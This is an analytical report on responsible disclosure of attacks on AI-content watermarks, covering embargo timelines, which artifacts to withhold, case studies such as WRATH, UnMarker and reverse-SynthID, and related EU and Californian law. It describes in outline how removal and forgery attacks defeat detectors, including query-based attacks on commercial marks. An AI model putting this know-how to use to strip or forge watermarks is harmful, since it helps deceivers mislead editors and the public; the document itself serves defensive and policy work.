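Suppose the researchers who study the imaginary company Tarnbrook plan to submit a paper to USENIX Security in the summer of 2026. Papers are due on 25 August, and the accompanying code and data on 28 August. USENIX promised decisions on 3 December and scheduled the conference for 11 to 13 August 2027. In one scenario, the researchers find that Tarnbrook's editing tool spreads its watermark over parts of a photograph it has not changed. In the other, they find a removal attack that works on every watermark they try, including Tarnbrook's.

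| Date | Fault in the editing tool | Attack on every watermark tested |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | Report to Tarnbrook; publication set for 8 September (day 90) | |
| 24 June | Tarnbrook reproduces the fault | |
| 13 July | | Report to Tarnbrook, its licensees and the designers of the academic schemes; publication set for 27 August (day 45) |
| 27 July | | Tarnbrook confirms the result and asks for six more months to train a new encoder |
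| 3 August | Tarnbrook repairs the tool on its own servers (day 54) | |
| 5 August | The researchers repeat the attack on new pictures, and it fails | |
| 10 August | | The researchers keep their date and send everyone a draft |
| 24 August | | Tarnbrook rewrites the page that explains its detector's results |
| 25 August | They submit the paper, with results from before and after the repair | They submit the paper |
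| 27 August | | Preprint and Tarnbrook's new page appear together |
| 28 August | Code and data go to the conference | Code and data go to the conference |
| 8 September | Preprint appears, and Tarnbrook publishes a notice | |
| 3 December | Decision | Decision |
| August 2027 | Talk, if accepted | Talk, if accepted |

The editing fault gets the longer embargo because Tarnbrook can use the time to repair it. Once the repair has passed the test on 5 August, the researchers could ask to publish early, and nothing would be lost if Tarnbrook agreed. They submit before the embargo ends, which is acceptable at a conference that keeps submissions private. If Tarnbrook had still been working on the repair on 8 September and had named a release date within two weeks, the researchers could have waited, as Google's company-wide policy would allow. Without such a date, they would have published and had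 to decide how much of the method to include.

Under the 30-day period that Project Zero plans for 2028, Tarnbrook's repair on day 54 would have come more than three weeks late. Researchers might reasonably keep to 90 days until there is evidence of how quickly companies can repair watermarks, especially if the fault is in the encoder. A fault that is easy to notice or an attack tool already in circulation would justify a shorter period.

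It is harder to decide when to publish the general attack, because CERT/CC and Anthropic both allow more time when the fix is a change to a standard or specification, and a new watermark seems to be that kind of fix. Tarnbrook's request for six months is therefore defensible. But its case is not strong, because every picture Tarnbrook has already made would keep the old watermark, and the same attack may work on the new one. During those six months, picture editors would keep treating "no watermark found" as a sign that a photograph is real.

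Tarnbrook could fairly answer that publication gives the attack to people who would never have devised it, and that a six-month delay would spare the public some fakes. The strength of that argument depends on whether others are close to the same discovery, which neither side knows. The researchers can compromise by publishing the result on 27 August, so that people stop over-trusting the detector, and discussing with Tarnbrook when to release the code. USENIX has requested code and data by 28 August, so the researchers would need to ask the organisers whether reviewers could examine the code without making it public.

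## What to publish and what to withhold

Tarnbrook's researchers could publish their result on one date and the code on another. Researchers have the same choice with almost any attack paper, because they can decide separately whether and when to publish its findings, explanations, programs and data.

### What each part of a paper gives away

The table orders the parts roughly by how much work they save someone who wants to misuse the attack. A defender may be the developer, the designer of another watermark, or a picture editor who relies on a detector.

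| Part | What a defender gains | What a misuser gains | What other scientists can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a weakness exists: which watermark, and whether the attack removes or forges it | A reason to stop over-trusting the detector | A hint about where to look | Nothing |
| General cause: the property of the watermark that makes the attack possible | Designers can look for the same property in their own schemes | A direction for research | Whether the explanation fits other schemes |
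| Measured results: success rates, picture quality, cost, access needed | The size of the problem, and which public claims to correct | The name of the weakest target | Whether the conclusions follow from the figures |
| Attacked images: samples from before and after the attack | Test material for a better detector | Little, if the samples show nothing misleading | Whether the damage is visible |
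| Method: a description that a specialist could follow | An attack to train against | A plan that still takes skill and time | Whether the attack works in other hands |
| Code: the programs that carry out the attack | A test to run the same day | A tool that needs little understanding | Whether the programs match the description |
| Trained attack models: networks that have already learned a particular mark | A ready-made opponent for a new detector | The finished attack, without the cost of training | How a newer attack compares |
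| Secret keys: values the detector needs to read the mark | Nothing, since the developer has them | A way to test removals in private, and often to forge | Whether the detector's results are right |

When an attack is simple, explaining why it works practically explains how to do it. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) attacked eight published schemes with freely available tools, and a specialist could work out most of their method from the title alone. They linked their code openly. By their account, anyone who can run a watermarking tool could carry out the attack, so withholding the code would have protected very little.

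Even the name of a product's watermark can help an attacker. In "Erasing the Invisible", a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, teams competed to remove watermarks from pictures. Bulychev and colleagues report that attacks using knowledge of the scheme removed more than attacks that did not. But keeping the name secret may protect a product less than a company expects. The same researchers trained a program to tell which of eight schemes had marked a picture, and it was right 88% to 95% of the time. It could not have identified a private scheme, though, because it was trained on only those eight.

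### WRATH

WRATH is the best example of researchers explaining why an attack works while withholding its code. Every developer wants watermarks to survive everyday edits. Jiang and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore and KAIST in South Korea, found that the edits a watermark does and doesn't survive reveal which features of a picture carry it. Most of the schemes they studied use much the same features in every picture, so what an attacker learns from some pictures also works on others.

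The attacker doesn't need to know how the watermark works and needs only yes-or-no answers from the detector. The attack on Amazon's Titan took fewer than 100 detector checks and about $14 worth of generated images. A cap of around ten checks a day, like Google's, would have delayed such an attacker by ten days at most, though Jiang and colleagues did not test Google's SynthID watermark.

The tests covered seven schemes, Amazon's and six academic ones. The attack removed the watermark from more than half of the pictures for every scheme, which no rival attack did, and from up to 95% for the weakest. The pictures stayed acceptable for five schemes, including Amazon's, but removing StegaStamp or Gaussian Shading could leave visible damage.

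The headline forgery rate of 100% comes from the academic schemes. Amazon's mark held up much better. When the researchers tried to forge it on pictures from four versions of another generator, Stable Diffusion, Amazon's detector accepted 7% to 22% of the forgeries, compared with 1% to 5% of the same kinds of pictures before the attack. The attack raised the acceptance rate by an average of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 99 for Gaussian Shading and 70 for StegaStamp. A reader who saw only the abstract ("successfully attacks all evaluated schemes") would not guess that someone trying to discredit one particular photograph would usually have failed.

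One possible reason is that Titan's mark followed the outlines of objects, as HiddenLayer had found in 2024, and so varied more from picture to picture than the other marks did. Jiang and colleagues could not measure this because they had no unmarked originals of Titan's pictures.

The researchers write that WRATH forged every scheme more successfully than earlier attacks, but their full results show that the method of Dong and colleagues did better on Stable Signature, with an average gain of 72 points against WRATH's 63. That method also damaged the pictures more. This discrepancy is a good reason to publish measurements in full even when the code stays private.

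Jiang and colleagues' comparison with Dong and colleagues did not show whether Amazon's March 2025 update had stopped the earlier attack on its mark. The trained models that Dong and colleagues supplied covered only three academic schemes, and Jiang and colleagues left out every scheme that the models did not cover. Publicly posting a model that forged Amazon's mark would have been dangerous, so Dong and colleagues were probably right not to supply one, but this left Amazon's customers without a retest. Amazon could have run one privately and published the result.

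In the WRATH paper, Jiang and colleagues say they gave Amazon enough detail to support a repair and "will withhold code and artifacts that could be used to replicate the attack". The paper still explains the method, and the researchers' conference slides present the cause, the results and the remedy. Sun, one of the researchers, lists the paper as accepted in March 2026 by the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which met that May. The symposium requires authors to disclose vulnerabilities by the deadline for answering reviewers, so Amazon had heard about the attack by March unless the organisers made an exception.

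The remedy is the most useful part of the paper for a defender. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), the features that carried the mark in two pictures from the same scheme overlapped by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.16 for pictures from different schemes. RivaGAN, an older scheme that chooses features to suit each picture, had an overlap of only 0.21, and WRATH could not reliably find its mark. Changing the hidden message made little difference, so that alone is unlikely to be enough.

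Varying the secret keys worked better. When Gaussian Shading used more than 20 keys across 100 pictures, the attackers' program could tell marked pictures from unmarked ones no better than chance. But the newest schemes that randomise the mark this way often lose it after a tiny geometric change to the picture, so a developer who followed the advice today would replace one weakness with another.

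Jiang and colleagues give no date for releasing the code. One reason for keeping it secret is weaker now that Titan has closed, but the attack also works on other schemes, so care is still needed.

### Withholding only a setting or a key

Researchers have less to decide about what to publish when the developer can fix the flaw. Wickens and Schulz explained their attack on Titan after Amazon had fixed the editing flaw, so a reader could not simply repeat it on the live service. No such fix exists for the attacks in two 2026 papers, and the researchers in each case withheld something much smaller than the code.

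Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, asked whether watermarks and signed metadata are reliable enough for courts and military commanders. They altered 12,000 AI-made images, recordings and videos in six ways, including two published removal attacks and a combination of both. After the published attacks, the detectors for three academic watermarks recognised 9% to 24% of the items, at a cut-off that allows one false alarm in a thousand. The researchers told the schemes' designers before releasing their data, and are withholding for 90 days the settings that remove the most marks.

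Withholding the attack settings for 90 days protects very little, because both attacks were already public and anyone willing to try different settings could find effective ones. It also prevents others from repeating the most damaging results. The researchers do not say when the 90 days began. They also promise to release the settings of every alteration, along with software that reproduces their main figures, but they cannot keep that promise while settings are withheld. They describe their data as public in some places and as available on request in others. A narrow, temporary restriction is sensible, but it needs a start date and a list of exactly what is withheld.

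Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, withheld only the secret keys. They studied the traces that removal attacks leave behind, and trained programs to recognise pictures that had gone through each of six attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the programs detected at least 99% of these pictures. In a separate test of 750 attacked pictures, only one evaded both the watermark detector and the new program while staying close to the original. A developer could use such programs as a second check, but the researchers warn against treating a positive result as proof, because each program was trained on the attack it was meant to detect and ordinary editing can resemble an attack.

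The researchers released the trained programs, the scripts and a score for every image, so anyone can recalculate the published rates or run the programs on the same pictures. They withheld the keys, so nobody else can repeat the check for the watermark itself, as they acknowledge. They argue that withholding the keys limits misuse without eliminating it. The benefit seems slight, because they marked the pictures themselves for research and the keys do not appear to protect any company's product. A researcher who finds a key that a company uses should send it only to that company, because no reader needs it to check a paper.

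Publishing the detection programs lets attackers practise evading them. Goonatilake and Ateniese tried this with the output of one attack and evaded a program 99.97% of the time. A newly trained program then separated the altered pictures from clean ones perfectly. Defenders who use the published programs will therefore have to keep retraining them.

### Why other scientists ask for the code

Repeat tests of watermark attacks don't always agree with the originals. *A Crack in the Bark* (Lin and Juarez, 2025) retested attacks on the semantic watermark Tree-Ring. One attack came from WAVES, a widely used benchmark that compares 26 variants of removal attacks. The detector still recognised 48% of the attacked pictures, whereas An and colleagues, who built WAVES, had reported 99%. For an attack from another paper, the detector recognised 14% of the pictures, whereas the original researchers had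 reported 5%.

Conflicting results don't prove that anyone was careless, since these attacks have many settings. But a designer who trusted the WAVES figure would have thought Tree-Ring nearly immune to an attack that defeated it about half the time in other tests. When both teams publish their code, a third team can find out why the results differ.

Lin and Juarez released all their code and the images they used for training. They reasoned that few attackers would have any use for the material because nobody had deployed Tree-Ring. That is a good reason, but it would no longer apply if a company later adopted Tree-Ring, and the researchers could not take back copies people had already downloaded.

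Benchmarks tend to be released in full because their purpose is to let everyone run the same test. WAVES, for example, came with its code. Contest organisers can release less. They have to give entrants marked pictures, but they can withhold the keys and the detector and return only scores. They cannot keep the methods secret for long, because the entrants want to publish. Goonatilake and Ateniese already list the winning entry from the "Erasing the Invisible" contest among the known removal attacks.

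### What conferences require

Security conferences increasingly expect authors to share artifacts, so a researcher who withholds them may have to defend the decision. USENIX Security has the strictest rules. For its 2026 meeting, it told authors to share all artifacts openly or justify each omission when they submitted the paper. If the reviewers rejected a justification, the authors had to share the material or the paper would not be published. Unpublished attacks on software were among the examples of material that authors might be allowed to withhold.

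An exception covered only the item it was granted for, so a team allowed to withhold dangerous attack code still had to publish its harmless analysis scripts. USENIX could withdraw its acceptance of the paper if the team withheld the scripts.

The grounds for an exception have since broadened. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) accepted withholding "to prevent adversarial methods from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed". This suits a fault like the one in Titan's editing tool, where the reason for secrecy ends once the fault is repaired. It suits a general attack badly, because a full defence may never exist and the exception could then last forever. For the 2027 meeting, USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) simply lists "adversarial risk" as a reason. That covers general attacks, but it also makes it easier to withhold code without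 saying when the risk will pass.

Under the 2027 rules, authors should still give the withheld material to the reviewers if possible, and the reviewers must keep it confidential. This answers much of the scientific objection to withholding, since independent reviewers can at least look at the code.

IEEE S&P, where WRATH appeared, is less strict about sharing than USENIX. Its 2026 rules strongly encouraged authors to share artifacts but did not require it, so Jiang and colleagues could withhold theirs without having to persuade anyone. However, the IEEE S&P committee that tries to reproduce authors' results accepts only material that they have released or will release later. USENIX's equivalent committee will test artifacts in confidence even if they can never be made public, so the venue with stricter sharing rules can provide a better check on a secret attack.

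The exceptions help only researchers who ask for them. Cao and colleagues, who published MARKNULL at USENIX Security in 2026, made their trained models public. They could have argued for withholding at least those models until Google had replied.

### Between full release and secrecy

**Access on request** is the easiest arrangement to set up. Ma and colleagues used it with the vendors of the speech watermarks. Requests from strangers are harder to handle because an author has to judge from an email whether the sender is a scientist. Students who wrote the code also move on and stop answering. USENIX recommends depositing sensitive files in a permanent archive that lets the owner approve each download. The files then remain available when the owner changes jobs, but somebody still has to answer the requests.

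**Release to vetted researchers** replaces one author's judgement with a written rule. For instance, a university could give the code to anyone who maintains a watermark or has published work on one, if they agree not to share it. This is fairer than case-by-case decisions but tends to favour people with established positions, and a freelance journalist who wants to test a detector might not qualify. Each extra copy also makes a leak more likely.

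**Delayed release** works best with a calendar date. If release waits until a defence exists, it may never happen, and the developer has little reason to hurry. Researchers who want to allow for surprises can name a date and say what evidence would make them extend it.

A researcher can also publish a defence with the attack, as Jiang and colleagues did with their design advice and Goonatilake and Ateniese did with their trained programs. A newsroom's technical staff could try the programs this year. The design advice reaches users much later because it needs a new encoder. Neither defence cancels the harm of publishing the attack, and researchers should state which pictures their defence protects.

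### Whether withholding code still delays anyone

A common objection to withholding code is that it achieves little when the paper explains the method. Jiang and colleagues had to describe WRATH well enough to convince reviewers, and a competent programmer could rebuild it from that description. AI coding tools now do much of that programming. Silvanovich's worry that AI lets attackers work backwards from a patch applies even more strongly to a research paper, whose purpose is to explain the attack.

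The objection is right that withholding code will not stop skilled attackers, such as a government that wants to forge a watermark. But many people who want to pass off a fake picture don't want to build a tool themselves, even with AI help. They will use whatever they can download, and others turn published code into simple programs for them.

Attempts to rebuild an attack can also fall short. Lin and Juarez are specialists, but their result for the WAVES attack was only about half the reported figure. An AI tool can try many more settings than a person, but it has to check which ones work. It can check every attempt against a published scheme, but for a commercial watermark it needs the company's detector, where query limits slow it down.

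If AI tools make it quick to rebuild an attack, withholding the code offers less protection, but it also does less harm to science because other scientists can rebuild the attack too. An independent rebuild is in some ways a better test than running the original program, which would repeat any mistake in it. There is still a case for delaying the code's release by months, but not for keeping it secret permanently.

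Withholding matters more for parts that nobody can rebuild from a description, such as a secret key. Withholding a trained attack model forces attackers to collect pictures and train their own, but the pictures cost so little that this is a small obstacle. Leaving the method out of the paper would delay attackers more, but it would also leave other scientists nothing to test, so it is hard to justify for longer than a short embargo.

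The researchers could publish nearly everything about Tarnbrook's faulty editing tool on 8 September, once the repair is in place. The exception is any model that has learned Tarnbrook's mark. The repair, like Titan's, doesn't change the mark, so such a model might still forge it.

For the attack that works on every watermark, the researchers could publish the cause, the method, the results and a score for each image on 27 August, along with sample pictures of harmless subjects. The code would go to USENIX's reviewers in confidence the next day, and to Tarnbrook, its licensees and the academic designers if they asked. The researchers could then announce that they will release the code with the final version of the paper, due on 14 January 2027. That is about two weeks short of the six months Tarnbrook wanted, and the company could work on its new encoder in the meantime.

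## What the developer should confirm and tell the public

In the invented calendar, Tarnbrook's researchers publish a general removal attack on 27 August, and Tarnbrook posts a new page about its detector the same day. Readers need both because the researchers know only what happened to the pictures they tested. Only Tarnbrook can run the attack on thousands of its own pictures, look at the detector's internal scores and check whether the result holds for the version people are using that week. A company that asks a researcher to keep quiet for weeks or months should do some work in return and make part of it public.

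### What the developer owes

A developer should follow any automatic receipt with a reply that names the person handling the report. The reply should also confirm that the engineers who maintain the watermark have seen the report, since a bug bounty team may already have closed it as out of scope.

The engineers should then try to reproduce the attack, first on the researcher's files and then on a new sample of their own. They should tell the researcher how many pictures they used, which version of the detector they ran, and its false-alarm rate. "We could not reproduce this" is a fair answer if they explain what they tried.

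If the attack works, the developer should repair the weakness or explain why it won't. AWS repaired Titan's editing fault and gave the date. The developer's notice should also cover images made before the repair. When no repair exists, few companies want to announce that a known attack defeats their watermark and that they have no plans to replace it. But a company that has confirmed the attack and still advertises the watermark as hard to remove is knowingly misleading the people who rely on it.

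Crediting the researcher takes the company one line. For a doctoral student whose report earned no bounty, that credit may be the only reward. It also shows readers that the company took the finding seriously.

Correcting public claims matters most to people who never read attack papers. Suppose Tarnbrook's detector displayed "No watermark found. Tarnbrook did not make this picture." After confirming the attack, the company could change this to "No watermark found. Tarnbrook may still have made this picture" and add that a published attack hides the watermark in about four out of five cases. It would also have to tell the photo apps that license the watermark, because they may have copied the old wording.

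Simplified claims spread easily. In *Explaining SynthID*, Rijo (2026) promises to cover where detection fails, but the caption under the main picture reads "Crop it, compress it, screenshot it: SynthID's imperceptible mark stays inside the content". Someone who reads only the caption would not guess that an attacker might remove the mark on purpose.

Anthropic was more careful in August 2026, when it announced a watermark for text written by its Claude models. It said the mark survives light editing but not a complete rewrite, so users know roughly when a missing mark is no evidence about whether Claude wrote the text.

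### UnMarker and the 21% figure

UnMarker is the best-known case in which the public never got a usable answer. Kassis and Hengartner argue in *UnMarker* that to survive everyday edits, a watermark has to sit in the overall pattern of how pixel values vary across an image. Their removal attack disturbs that pattern without access to the detector or knowledge of the watermarking scheme.

The tests covered seven academic schemes, whose detectors had recognised every marked picture before the attack. Afterwards the detectors recognised none of the pictures from two schemes, 4% for Stable Signature, 11% and 31% for two others, 40% for Tree-Ring and 43% for StegaStamp. The Tree-Ring result is the most striking, because the attacks by Zhao and colleagues had barely affected that scheme. The attack took up to five minutes per picture on a rented graphics processor.

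SynthID was not one of the seven. Kassis told the technology news site The Register that its detection fell from 100% to about 21%, according to United Nations University's *UnMarker*. The University of Waterloo, where both researchers work, had announced the research on 23 July 2025 in *Watermarks cannot deter deepfakes*. A fuller copy of that announcement, *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, reports less precisely that the attack worked "more than 50 per cent of the time" on different AI models, including SynthID.

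Neither account gives the number of pictures tested, the version of SynthID or the detector's cut-off. A reader can't tell whether 21% means 210 pictures out of 1,000 or 3 out of 14. A result of 3 out of 14 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 51%.

The accounts also don't explain how the team got the detector's answers. In June 2025, only early testers on a waiting list could use Google's detector, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*. When Google launched the watermark, Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, told MIT Technology Review that only Google would be able to add or detect the marks if the tool was proprietary (*Google DeepMind has launched a watermarking tool for AI generated images*, 2023).

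It is only partly clear whether Google learned of the attack before publication. The preprint of *UnMarker* (2024) reports that the researchers asked providers for access to their systems "but never heard back", so they tested only open-source schemes. It doesn't name the providers, and a request for access is not a report of a flaw. The ethics statement does not mention warning any company before publication. The researchers released the code, and a footnote in the published paper gives its address.

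Publishing the preprint without first warning developers was defensible, because the researchers had broken only academic schemes and knew of no provider with a stable watermark on the market. The case for a warning became much stronger once they had a result on SynthID. They should also have published that result in a written report with its method, since a number given in an interview is hard to check or correct.

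Neither university quotes a reply from Google. Google had the detector and anybody could download the attack, so its engineers could have run the attack on a thousand SynthID pictures and published the share that the detector still recognised. A result of 21% would have shown picture editors how little a missing mark proves, and a result of 90% would have corrected a damaging claim.

A detector that recognises 21% of attacked fakes and almost never flags a real photograph still gives strong evidence when it finds a watermark, though a result of no watermark tells us almost nothing. United Nations University therefore misreads the figure when it describes detection below 50% as no better than random chance. A coin toss would flag half of all attacked fakes, but it would also flag half of all real photographs.

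Suppose the detector never flags real photographs, and an editor thinks there is an even chance that a picture came from Google's generator. If the detector recognises 99% of untampered fakes, a clean result lowers the chance of a fake from 50% to about 1%. If the forger has used an attack that leaves 21% of fakes detectable, a clean result lowers it only to 44%, and the editor can't tell which case applies.

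It is also unclear how much Google could have fixed. Kassis and Hengartner tried cleaning the attacked pictures with a published defence before running the detector, and detection fell further, to 15% for StegaStamp and 16% for Tree-Ring. They concluded that the attack destroys the watermark instead of hiding it, and that retraining the detector on attacked pictures would also fail, but they did not test this. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026), a paper from November, presents a scheme meant to withstand UnMarker.

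### Reverse-SynthID

In April 2026 a software developer who goes by Aloshdenny published a tool called reverse-SynthID, with its code and an account of how he built it. He claimed to have worked out the pattern of Google's SynthID watermark from finished Gemini pictures, without inside access, according to Weatherbed's report for The Verge, *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* He presented the work as a way to strip the watermark and to add it to other pictures. Gowal and colleagues had warned six months earlier that very simple pictures can reveal a watermark.

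Google rejected the claim. Its spokesperson Myriam Khan told Weatherbed that it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks", and called SynthID robust and effective. Aloshdeny had himself conceded that he could not delete the mark, and that the best he had managed was to confuse the detector until it gave up. He also praised SynthID's engineering.

Both statements can be true. If the tool defeated the detector on 30% of pictures, Aloshdenny would have a partly working attack, and Khan could still deny that it worked "systematically". That word has no agreed threshold, and neither side gave Weatherbed a success rate. Whether an attacker has deleted a mark or made it unreadable also matters little to a deceived reader, unless the detector reports that it is unsure.

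Khan's quoted sentence also concerns only removal, but the claim that the tool can add a mark is more worrying for photographers. A denial that included a number, such as how many of 500 doctored photographs the detector accepted, would have been far more useful than a general assurance.

Weatherbed had not tried the tool and wrote that she could not vouch for it. She judged that unskilled people could not yet download it and fool detectors. She did not mention whether Aloshdenny contacted Google before releasing it. If he did not, the release was full disclosure of a partly working attack. A private report might have produced a measured success rate, but it might also have gone unanswered, like the Waterloo researchers' requests.

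Interest in a removal tool is poor evidence that it works. After Anthropic's announcement in August, a tool that supposedly removed Claude's text watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that nobody had published evidence that it worked.

### Why a public checking page is not enough

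Nemecek and colleagues, writing about text watermarks, distinguish evidence about a published method from evidence about a company's own version, which may behave differently because outsiders can't see its settings. The same distinction clears up much of the confusion about image watermarks. UnMarker's results on seven academic schemes are evidence about methods, so the 21% figure, which is a claim about a product, still needs a test of that product.

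Google has made such testing easier for text than for images. It released the code for SynthID-Text in 2024, and within months Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev of ETH Zurich were investigating whether outsiders could detect, forge and remove its watermarks (*Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, 2024). They did not need Google's detector, but they tested the released code rather than the settings used in Gemini.

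For pictures, a journalist could now use Google's public checking page to try reverse-SynthID on a few examples, but the page doesn't allow anyone to measure the detector properly. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs to check about 3,000 real photographs and get no false alarms. At ten checks a day, that takes 300 days, and Google may change the detector in the meantime.

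A developer could instead offer a test service. It would issue a batch of newly watermarked images, so that nobody could accuse the researcher of choosing weak ones, and run the attacked versions through a fixed version of the detector. The researcher would get the results and the right to publish them.

Every answer may also help an attacker. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured that risk for text. Across four watermark variants, rewriting a text removed the mark in 70% to 95% of cases when the attacker had no detector. Access to a detector that answered only yes or no raised this to between 81% and 99%. When the detector revealed a score for each word, removal succeeded almost every time.

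The difference was larger for forgery. With a yes-or-no detector, the attacker could forge at most about 1% of texts, but with word-by-word scores this rose to 79% for one variant. A single overall score reveals nearly as much as scores for each word, because an attacker can make small changes to a text and see how the score changes.

These results suggest that yes-or-no answers are less risky for companies than scores, but they may not apply to images. WRATH, for example, needed only a few yes-or-no answers to attack Amazon's image watermark. A developer could reasonably keep a limit on public queries and offer a higher one to named researchers who agree to have their queries logged.

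Milis and colleagues propose another compromise, in which the company splits the mark between two secret keys and publishes a detector that uses only one. A forger who tunes a text to the public half leaves the private half unchanged, so the company can catch forgeries by checking for a mismatch between the halves. The strongest forgeries in their tests passed the ordinary check almost every time, but the mismatch check caught most of them.

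With a test service, the company controls the test. An **independent evaluator** would remove that control. Nemecek and colleagues want detectors that report scores, while Milis and colleagues show how dangerous public scores are. Showing the scores only to a vetted body would address both concerns. The evaluator could receive the researcher's code and the developer's detector in confidence, run one against the other, and publish the result without releasing either. This arrangement would have suited the dispute over UnMarker's 21%. But Nemecek and colleagues found that no body exists to carry out or accredit such audits.

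Evaluators have no agreed test. Existing benchmarks differ in their attacks, their measures and the false-alarm rates at which they compare detectors, so a company's watermark could pass one and fail another.

Developers can publish their watermarks' error rates under attack without a new institution. Google already measures how well its watermarks survive 30 kinds of alteration, and it could add a few well-known public attacks and update the results with each version. The figures should include the false-alarm rate and the type of pictures tested, and someone outside the company should be able to request the test set.

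A company might object that this would show attackers which method works best. That objection is fair for an attack that is still private but weak for UnMarker, whose code has been public for more than a year. Attackers can now try it on Google's own checking page, while picture editors have no reliable figure.

### What the law requires in December 2026

**Article 50 of the EU's AI Act** has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable form and make sure it can be detected as AI-made. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

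Under that wording, a successful removal attack does not by itself prove a breach, because no known watermark resists every attack. A regulator would have a stronger case if the company had ignored a researcher's report of an easy attack with a known fix. Private reports could therefore matter as evidence, although Article 50 does not require a company to answer them.

The date may differ for generators that were on the market before August. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving them until 2 February 2027 to comply with the marking rule, as part of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Anyone who wants to rely on Article 50 against an older generator should check the final text of the amendment. Anthropic's promise to mark Claude's text covers only models released after 2 August.

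The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content is a voluntary companion to Article 50 of the AI Act. About 190 organisations had signed it by August, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. It accepts watermarking as one way of marking content and commits signatories to providing detection systems. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, writes that the AI Act will eventually require companies to offer free checks to every EU citizen, and cites "Commitment 2". That commitment is in the Code, so it binds only signatories.

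Under an early draft of the Code from December 2025, signatories would make their marks withstand both ordinary edits and deliberate attacks, and would test them. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the final Code does not set a shared test, name an independent auditor or provide a common interface for detectors. A signatory that receives a report of a removal attack therefore has no agreed standard for deciding whether the watermark has failed. The company and the researcher are left to argue about words such as "robust", as Google and Aloshdenny did.

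Since 2 August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to give the public a free tool for checking whether their AI created or altered a picture, video or recording. These companies must also put a hidden disclosure in what their generators make. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible.

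The Act also requires companies to collect users' feedback on how well the detector works and to use relevant feedback when they try to improve it. A researcher could report a removal or forgery result this way, and so could a photographer like Berg who believes the detector is wrong. But the Act sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't require the company to publish what it learns. It lets companies limit access to the detector in response to demonstrable security risks, which would probably cover a daily cap.

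The EU's Cyber Resilience Act seems like it should fill the gap, because it deals directly with vulnerabilities. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They must also send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

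These duties probably don't apply to most watermark attacks. The Act counts a vulnerability as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Someone who strips the watermark from an image on their own computer has not entered anyone else's system, and neither has a forger who uploads a doctored photograph to a public detector. The Act also mainly covers products that people install or buy and the remote services those products depend on, whereas many image generators are websites.

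An attack could still fall within the rules if it involved an intrusion. For example, if criminals used a flaw in a phone's software to steal the secret key the phone uses to mark pictures, the flaw would be a reportable vulnerability, however lawyers classified the watermark. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will also need a policy on coordinated disclosure and a contact address for reports. A researcher with a watermark attack on such a phone could write to that address, though the manufacturer could reply that a removable watermark is not a vulnerability.

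## Whether notifying developers first reduces misuse and misinformation

Researchers who hold back a watermark attack for 45 or 90 days leave people trusting a detector that the researchers know to be unreliable. The case for doing so depends on four claims:

1. Publication would teach some deceivers something they did not already know.
2. The developer can do something useful during the embargo.
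3. What the developer does protects the people who rely on the watermark.
4. The delay costs those people less than it saves them.

Keeping an attack secret after notifying the developer protects nobody if deceivers already have tools that work equally well, and at best postpones the harm if the developer can't act. Either condition may hold for one attack and not another, so a researcher has to check both each time.

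### What deceivers could already do

The best evidence on novelty comes from comparison tests of MARKNULL, the removal attack from August 2026. Cao and colleagues ran it and seven earlier attacks on the same 20 pictures, which they had made with Google's Imagen 3 generator. Six of the earlier attacks defeated SynthID on every picture, and the seventh failed on all of them.

The researchers could not run Google's detector themselves, so they asked Gemini whether each picture carried the mark. This test is indirect, but Gemini still recognised the mark in all 20 pictures after the attack that failed, so it was not simply missing marks.

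With only 20 pictures, an attack that succeeds every time could still have a true success rate as low as 83%. The result for UnMarker, one of the six, also fits badly with the figure Kassis gave The Register, which implied that UnMarker hid SynthID's mark about 79% of the time. At that rate, 20 successes in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. The two tests probably used different pictures, settings or versions of SynthID, and neither number is a reliable guide to today's detector without a new test.

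Even so, the finding weakens the case for secrecy about removing SynthID's mark. One of the six older attacks took about a second or less per picture. Cao and colleagues combined several measures of picture quality into a relative score from 0 to 5 for ranking the attacks. The fast older attack scored 3.66, compared with 3.87 for MARKNULL and 3.70 for its faster version, so someone who already had the older tool gained little from MARKNULL.

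MARKNULL improved on earlier attacks mainly against academic schemes that had resisted them. The detector for one such scheme, SleeperMark, still read 99.8% of the hidden message's bits correctly after the fast older attack, but only 43% after MARKNULL, which is no better than guessing. Deceivers learned mainly that the old tools worked on SynthID, which anyone could have found out by trying them on a few pictures and asking Gemini to check for the watermark.

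People who want to deceive others also get better tools when nobody publishes an attack. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used general-purpose AI image editors to strip hidden signals from pictures. Their eight case studies included academic watermarks and tools that protect artists' work. The editors outperformed the specialised attacks they were compared with, and more capable editors did better. If that pattern continues, these signals will get easier to remove with each new generation of image models, whatever security researchers publish.

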